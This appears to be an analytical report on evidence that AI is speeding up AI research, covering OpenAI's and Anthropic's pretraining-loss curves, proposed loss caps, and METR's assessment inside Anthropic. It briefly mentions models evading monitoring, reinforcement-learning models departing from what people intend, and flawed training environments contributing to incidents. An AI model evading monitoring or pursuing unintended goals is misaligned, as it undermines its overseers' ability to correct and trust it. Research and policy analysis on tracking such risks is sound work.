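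METR judged a speedup in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main public archive nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers need not mean more important results. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, followed in November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

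METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, the field closest to this report's subject. The chess engine Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 and then became regular again. AI systems had made five of the contributions, and those five together accounted for a fairly small share of the improvement.

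One of the seven series soon ended. It tracked the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. Then OpenAI's AI-generated proof settled it at exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). That step was about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. The proof also shows that no lower value is possible, so the jump can't be the start of a trend.

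The flat series in August are weak evidence against a software-led acceleration. METR thinks it plausible that AI companies are finding efficiency gains at an increasing rate and keeping them private. The companies have announced a few gains. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI said that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Public competitions may also miss such gains because Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help with frontier model development, so outside researchers who use it on problems like nanoGPT may get less help than Anthropic's own staff.

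## OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss

Outsiders can't test a model until its developer releases it, but the developer can measure pretraining loss as soon as pretraining ends, using the same text for every model. Companies have almost always kept these numbers secret. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell much faster from early 2026. The chart plotted loss against dates and gave no figures for training compute, and readers disagreed about what caused the faster decline.

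Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

### A plateau, then a steep fall

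OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki associates a model at about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

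Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the data, the same kind of fit that Epoch AI used on the ECI. The break came in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten.

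The slow line before the break averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, then hardly moved for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and that GPT-5.5's was close to that of GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. So GPT-5.5, from April 2026, only returned to a level OpenAI had reached more than a year earlier, and loss fell below that level only in later models.

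### How large a change the break implies

A scaling law gives a sense of how much would have had to change. Suppose loss depends on effective compute E as

L = L₀ + k/E^γ

where k and γ are constants and L₀ is the floor. If g is the yearly growth rate of E on a natural-log scale, then

yearly fall in loss = γ × g × (L − L₀)

If effective compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly, because L approaches its floor. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, g has to rise at least 7.1-fold, whatever the values of k, γ and L₀. The new yearly growth factor must therefore be at least the old one raised to the power of 7.1. The table shows the result for three assumed growth factors and for both ends of METR's range.

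| Yearly growth in E before 2026 | After, if loss falls 4 times as fast | 7.1 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5× | 18× | 58× |
| 2× | 16× | 137× | 1,024× |
| 12× | 21,000× | 46 million× | 62 billion× |

The bottom row uses the example from the first section, in which training compute grew 4× a year and efficiency 3×. No company could have increased effective compute 46-million-fold in a year. Either OpenAI's pretraining had been improving much more slowly than in the example before 2026, or something changed the relation between effective compute and loss on this code.

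The top row is easier to believe. Growth of 18× a year is about 9× over the nine months from February to November. Tripling both training compute and efficiency would be enough, as would a 9× rise in either one alone. The loss figures would look the same in each case.

### Possible causes and their predictions

Five kinds of explanation are worth considering, and they make different predictions about data that OpenAI has not published.

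| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | New models lie further along the old curve | Small runs at a fixed budget show no gain |
| Better algorithms or data | New models lie below the old curve | Small runs improve too, unless the gain depends on scale |
| Recovery from a stalled period | Either pattern, or both | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
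| AI-assisted research | New models lie below the old curve | Developers with similar AI tools also speed up |
| Measurement artefact | The pattern changes with the test text | The break shrinks or disappears on other text |

Some of these explanations can be true together. AI-assisted research is one possible source of better algorithms, so a chart of loss against compute could not separate its effect from that of ordinary human research. Recovery from a stall could involve both larger runs and better methods.

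Increasing a model's size can by itself lower loss substantially. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, a difference that would have taken more than a year on the slow trend. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes the difference to GPT-4.5's larger size. OpenAI then went back to smaller models for a while, which probably flattened the curve before 2026 and made the later fall look more abrupt.

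One version of the artefact explanation concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a sample of code into 100 tokens and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 on each, or 91 in total. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 95 longer tokens, a better model with a total loss of 86 would have a loss of 0.905 per token. The chart would show almost no progress even though the total had fallen by more than 5%. An uncorrected change could therefore help explain the plateau after GPT-4, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

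The test text is a more serious worry. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and has argued that recent models do better on code partly because developers focus more on code when training them. Developers can choose how much code to put in the training mix, and Raschka cites this choice as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

Models with downloadable parameters provide some evidence against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 such models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. He corrected for differences between tokenizers. The results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his estimate of how fast capability rises at a fixed loss. But these results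 can't show whether OpenAI had begun training on text that closely resembles its own codebase.

OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small. That matters less for the trend than it might seem, because every model is tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses. It would matter more if the sample were mostly one kind of code that recent models happened to learn well. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the curve, and a fall this large over several models looks mostly real.

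Training compute for each of the 13 models would be the most useful addition. It would show how much of the fall in loss larger runs explain. For that, OpenAI would also have to publish a scaling curve for one unchanged method, so that readers could convert loss into compute. Repeating a small training run at a fixed budget, as a later section describes, would measure better methods more directly. Loss per character on several kinds of text would test whether the fall is an artefact. To separate AI-assisted research from a backlog of human ideas, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI developed each important method and how much of the work its models did.

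### Delays at OpenAI

The most detailed case for a stall and recovery is *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion site LessWrong. The break falls close to the completion of a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described Spud as the product of two years of research coming together at once. According to gw, OpenAI was also widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years.

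On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then scaled up in several steps using computing power it already had. The timing fits, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is certain, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

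The plateau in the loss data supports this view, and so does the early part of the record. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in about a year at most. The 2026 pace of 0.156 a year is faster than that if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were a full year apart, but slower if they were only a few months apart, so OpenAI may simply have returned to a speed it had reached before.

Even if the fall came mostly from a backlog, OpenAI's models could have helped engineers fix the failed runs or combine two years of ideas. Brockman's description doesn't show how much they contributed, and a company has reasons to present a new model as the result of years of work. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall should slow over the next year as OpenAI runs out of old ideas and spare computing power. Pachocki instead thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon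 as 2027. A continued steep fall would count against the backlog explanation, especially if OpenAI's training compute grew at only the usual rate.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

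Nobody can rank the two companies by these curves. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A loss of 0.8 on repetitive code might be a worse result than 0.9 on difficult code. Even the yearly fall in loss depends on the text used to measure it. The safest comparison is the ratio of each company's recent pace to its earlier pace, because the units cancel.

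By that standard, OpenAI's change was more dramatic. METR updated its analysis after seeing Anthropic's data and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. That fits the idea that OpenAI had fallen behind and was catching up, though METR wasn't replying to gw. But if Anthropic's milder speedup is real, delays at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Both companies might have had more chips, better data or more help from AI.

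Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Grok-3 had passed that level in February 2025, so models much more capable than Grok-3 were trained with less compute. This is good evidence that methods had improved across the industry.

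McCandlish's statement is weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because it gives only an upper limit and "most" allows for exceptions such as Claude Mythos, for which Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP. It also doesn't cover the three internal models, which include the one with the largest recent drop in loss. If Anthropic had published even rough compute figures for each point on its curve, outsiders could have checked whether the later models lay below the earlier models' scaling curve.

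### Capability gains that loss misses

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. His examples use AECI scores, as the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals almost a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's best models before Mythos. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw a smaller version of the same effect with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

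GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. An observer watching only loss would also have seen very little change at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models roughly doubled the rate at which public capability scores rose.

### Why capability indices kept to their trend

The mismatch went the other way in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but neither the ECI nor MCI, METR's own capability index, showed a break. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

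The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A model can improve at this even if its pretraining loss barely changes. Both indices allow flexible use of output tokens, so they reflect such improvements, whereas loss does not. How much each source of progress contributed to OpenAI's models has varied over the years.

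Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a capability index rises 14 points every year. In 2025, better pretraining contributes 2 points and better use of output tokens contributes 12. In 2026, pretraining contributes 9 and use of output tokens contributes 5. The index rises in a straight line through both years, but pretraining loss falls much faster in 2026.

This would require gains in the use of output tokens to have slowed around the time pretraining sped up. That is possible if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from that work to pretraining, but the timing would be a convenient coincidence. A fairly simple test would be to score the models again with a fixed allowance of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in those scores should change in early 2026, as the trend in loss did.

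Some of the discrepancy may come from combining companies in one trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, separates the ECI records of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of capability growth roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's trend follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide a change of pace at another company.

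The lack of a break in the ECI is not strong evidence in any case. A moderate speedup could take well over a year to push new records outside Epoch AI's prediction band, and OpenAI published its data only about nine months after the bend in its loss.

### Loss as a limit

Pachocki's post lists four problems with a limit on loss, which are summarised in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond directly to tests that a developer can act on, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, think a competent third party could solve the first problem quite easily by creating a shared test dataset.

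Developers could easily game a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could change its training in ways that worsened the measured loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so is its loss. Auditors could spot such an obvious trick by reading the code and training data, or by briefly training the model further to check for hidden ability. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be legitimate.

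Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The limit would probably still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov found that the ECI of open models rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as at the frontier. If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could easily be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They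 still support the proposal as a start, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic progress and an independent body to judge compliance.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these comes closest to measuring the cause of progress, but no company can get it from a training run as it can with loss.

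### Loss as a warning sign

Many of these problems are less severe for a government that only wants to monitor progress. A developer has less reason to distort a number that the government doesn't use to restrict it, and the government can follow one company's trend without comparing it to another's. Loss can also show changes that don't appear in public test results. If OpenAI had reported each result when pretraining finished, a government might have noticed the change by the summer of 2026, while public capability scores still looked ordinary.

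A loss curve without compute figures can show that pretraining changed, but not whether hardware or software caused the change. A few very large runs or a software-led acceleration could produce the same fall in loss, and a backlog of delayed work could produce a temporary version of either. A speedup confined to reinforcement learning might not appear in the curve.

A cap on loss would make compute figures even more important. Companies could keep improving their algorithms without training a model past the cap, and Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could be stolen, or released all at once if a company broke the agreement. The published loss would stay flat as algorithms improved, but the training compute needed to reach the cap would fall. If a company needed 10²⁶ FLOP one year and 2 × 10²⁵ the next, on the same test and without gaming it, its pretraining would have become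 five times as efficient.

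## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

For eleven weeks in 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to unpublished figures, including the company's training compute. METR published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and they guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

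### Access to internal data

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a fuller list from METR that includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

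Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

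Despite these pressures, the evaluators don't seem to have set out to find a speedup. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

### The rise in benchmark scores

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

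Mowshowitz reports that an Anthropic system card for a Haiku model had put the speedup at about 1.7, and that newer, unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in otherwise normal progress, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

The confidence interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR suggests two explanations for the difference from 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. OpenAI's models led for much of the earlier period. If tuning inflated their scores, the later shift to Anthropic's models would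 make recent progress look slower than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

METR judged overall that the speedup was about 2x, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks broader real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

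### Ruling out training compute

Training compute had been growing for years, so it could explain why progress sped up only if its growth had accelerated. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and was confident that this had not happened. This is the most convincing part of the attribution because it requires little more than comparing two growth rates in the company's own records. The finding also fits Sam McCandlish's later statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

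If the AECI trend is right, Anthropic's progress was therefore accelerating, led by software. In the spring, outsiders had been unable to tell whether the same was true of Mythos, mainly because they didn't know its training compute.

The finding also implies that algorithmic progress more than doubled. Let s be the share of earlier growth in effective compute, on a log scale, that came from algorithms. If total growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the increase:

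new algorithmic pace / old algorithmic pace = 1 + 1/s

The pace of algorithmic progress rises 3.3-fold with the 44% share from the first section's example and 2.6-fold with a 62% share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar range of 2.5× to 3×, then widens it to 2× to 3× because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be more useful than this calculation, but Anthropic redacted them.

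Ruling out training compute does not show that AI sped up progress, because "algorithms" here covers everything except the amount of training compute. For example, if Anthropic had moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning was giving larger gains per FLOP, progress could have sped up while total training compute stayed on trend.

### The guess of 80%

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and called this judgment substantially uncertain. The guess doesn't cover the whole period since October 2025, because METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup at the start.

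Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mostly to AI, as Cotra notes. The public parts suggest that METR ruled out other explanations. Training compute had not grown faster. METR had headcount data to check whether hiring had sped up, and Cotra's own model assumes the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate. The interviews offer more direct evidence. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes one researcher who said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another credited "claudification" with letting staff try many more experiments at once.

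METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of AI's effect must therefore have come from making people more productive.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7×. Two calculations give that answer. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Alternatively, if AI supplies 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic without AI would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and 2/1.2 is 1.67. Applying the log version to speedups of 1.3 and 3, which METR would not find surprising, gives 1.2× and 2.4×. The whole team now forecasts that AI researchers able to replace the best human teams will probably arrive in 2027, a forecast that relies heavily on a guess.

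nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the change. Nobody attributed OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024 to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. The simplest explanation may be that the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later.

METR's view is partly compatible with this, since METR accepts that other factors helped in late 2025. But for AI to be the main cause now, its contribution must have grown as the other factors faded, keeping total progress at about twice the old pace. Such a shift is possible, but it would not be visible in AECI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

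Separate trends for pretraining and reinforcement learning would help settle the disagreement. METR saw data on both but published no figures for acceleration at individual stages of training, or for AI's share of it. Anthropic's pretraining loss seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, though the change is much less clear than OpenAI's. A delayed gain from reinforcement learning would not make pretraining loss fall faster, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

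### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a method that explains Anthropic's speedup could help a competitor catch up.

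METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't compare the growth of training compute before and after October 2025, or see how much more efficient Anthropic's methods became. They also can't test METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

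METR's judgment deserves considerable weight because METR saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another group with the same access might have estimated 50% or 90% instead of 80%, and readers can't tell from the published material how likely that is.

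Even the private version lacks METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

A government could in principle see more than the public does. Anthropic's reason for not publishing the redacted evidence is a much weaker reason not to show it to officials in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and related information.

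### R&D compute as a rival explanation

METR is confident about training compute, but not about the rest of Anthropic's R&D compute, such as the chips it uses for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues from this gap that AI's share of the speedup is below half.

The argument uses a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. This one comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

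pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI systems. Doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress 1.46-fold, doubling R&D compute alone raises it 1.37-fold, and doubling both doubles it. Labour and compute depend on each other because researchers come up with the ideas worth testing and need chips to find out which ones work.

Suppose AI makes each researcher twice as productive. Anthropic then has twice as many ideas to test, and if chips cost the same as before, it pays to double R&D compute as well. The pace of progress doubles. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI:

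AI labour: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%

R&D compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%

The remaining 20% comes from other causes. One researcher METR interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks that is true only because Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips.

#### The cost of more chips

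Labour and compute scale evenly only if each additional chip-hour costs the same as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and it diverts the most easily spared chips first, so each further one costs more.

A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let the marginal cost rise by a factor of m with each doubling of R&D compute, and let ε = log₂ m. A company that places the same value on each additional unit of progress will then buy less compute, and

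AI's share of the joint gain = (0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε)

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15× | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 4× | 85% | 68% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile, because AI's share returns to half of the whole speedup if the marginal cost rises by only 15% per doubling. The case against an 80% share is stronger. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that costs would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling for AI to reach 80% of the joint gain, which is about 64% of the whole speedup. If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than the equation assumes, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even when costs rise fourfold.

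#### Slow reallocation and the value of labour

Anthropic may also have been unable to move compute into research quickly. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain at constant cost, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories weren't reconsidering how to divide their compute every month, which would make such a long delay unlikely. This seems right for chips that Anthropic already had, but new data centres take longer, and contracts with customers may limit how much compute it can take from them.

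Another possible reply is that labour matters more than the exponent of 0.55 implies. With full scaling at constant cost, AI's share of the joint gain equals that exponent, so the exponent would have to be about 0.8 for this reply to work. Tadepalli finds an even more lopsided split of 90 to 10 implausible, citing Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff. If a company's budget reflects how much each input adds to progress, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55. But past spending may be a poor guide if AI tools have changed how much useful work researchers get from each experiment.

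#### Whether R&D compute rose above its trend

A harder problem for the objection is that R&D compute, like training compute, had already been growing for years, and it contributes to a speedup only if it rises above its old trend. If algorithmic progress became two to three times as fast and Tadepalli's model is right, R&D compute would have had to reach about 1.7 to 2.4 times its trend level. Kwa (2026) puts compute growth at about threefold a year. If R&D compute had been growing at that rate, it would have had to grow five- to sevenfold in the year to October 2026.

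If Anthropic's total compute only tripled in that year, the share used for research would have had to become 1.7 to 2.4 times as large. That would be impossible if research already used 60% of the compute. The objection therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic divided its compute before the speedup and whether the total grew faster than usual. Quarterly figures for R&D compute would answer both questions.

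#### Two meanings of credit

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of additional R&D compute because that compute became worth using only once AI could supply more experiments. This is defensible when estimating what would have happened without AI, since Anthropic would not have made the additional investment and the full 80% is therefore attributable to AI. For estimating the effect of a limit on R&D compute, the relevant figure is the 36% that the limit could directly remove.

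A government should care about both numbers. If most of the speedup came from AI labour alone, restricting chips would do less to slow it. If additional experiments were essential, caps on R&D compute like those the AI Futures Project proposed would be more effective.

The distinction also affects what the assessment implies about the future. Davidson argues that Anthropic has already had about a twofold speedup from more labour without hitting a compute bottleneck, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the theory that compute limits research. That inference is much weaker if Anthropic expanded its R&D compute at the same time. Even if the inference holds, Davidson thinks a bottleneck could appear later.

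### What uplift measurements could settle

Measurements of how much AI helps each researcher could distinguish between these explanations. If R&D compute rose along with AI labour, a fairly small productivity gain would be enough to explain the speedup. If compute stayed on trend, AI would have had to make researchers much more productive. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents and is based on the assumption that AI and any additional compute together account for 80% of the speedup on a log scale.

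| Speedup in algorithmic progress | Uplift needed if R&D compute rises in step | Uplift needed if R&D compute stays on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7× | 2.7× |
| 2.5× | 2.1× | 3.8× |
| 3× | 2.4× | 4.9× |

Cotra's figure is much higher. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress from labour alone requires a four- to ninefold uplift. Cotra then raises this to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. The same correction would raise every figure in the table.

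#### Merged code

Kwa's estimate comes from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic contributors merged per day. If a researcher originally spent a fraction β of working time on code, and code output rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, then

uplift = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, the estimated uplift is 2.83×. This estimate barely changes if code and other research work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It falls to between 2.3× and 2.7× if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×, though others at METR disagree.

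Lines of code may also have become less valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, by the central estimate. Correcting for this reduces Anthropic's rise in output to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8× and 2.1×.

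These figures fit the middle column better, which favours Tadepalli. But they cover April to June, several months before METR finished its work, and output per person was rising fast. It was 2.5 times its pre-AI level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code. A 1.3× gain on other work would raise the estimate from 2.83× to 3.22×. By October, the true figure could easily have been in the right-hand column.

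#### Surveys

Self-reports cover an even wider range. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, staff reported a median of 4×. Cotra mentions informal reports of about 12× from staff using the company's newest internal models.

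Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a 4× uplift as AI help that the company would value as much as having every technical employee do four hours of any kind of work in one hour without AI. Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos helped this much. People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Estimates from 2× to 12× can't be used to distinguish between the table's two columns, and Anthropic could measure its R&D compute far more precisely than its staff's productivity.

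### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic has its own reason to care about the attribution. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses this threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
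- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's results to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

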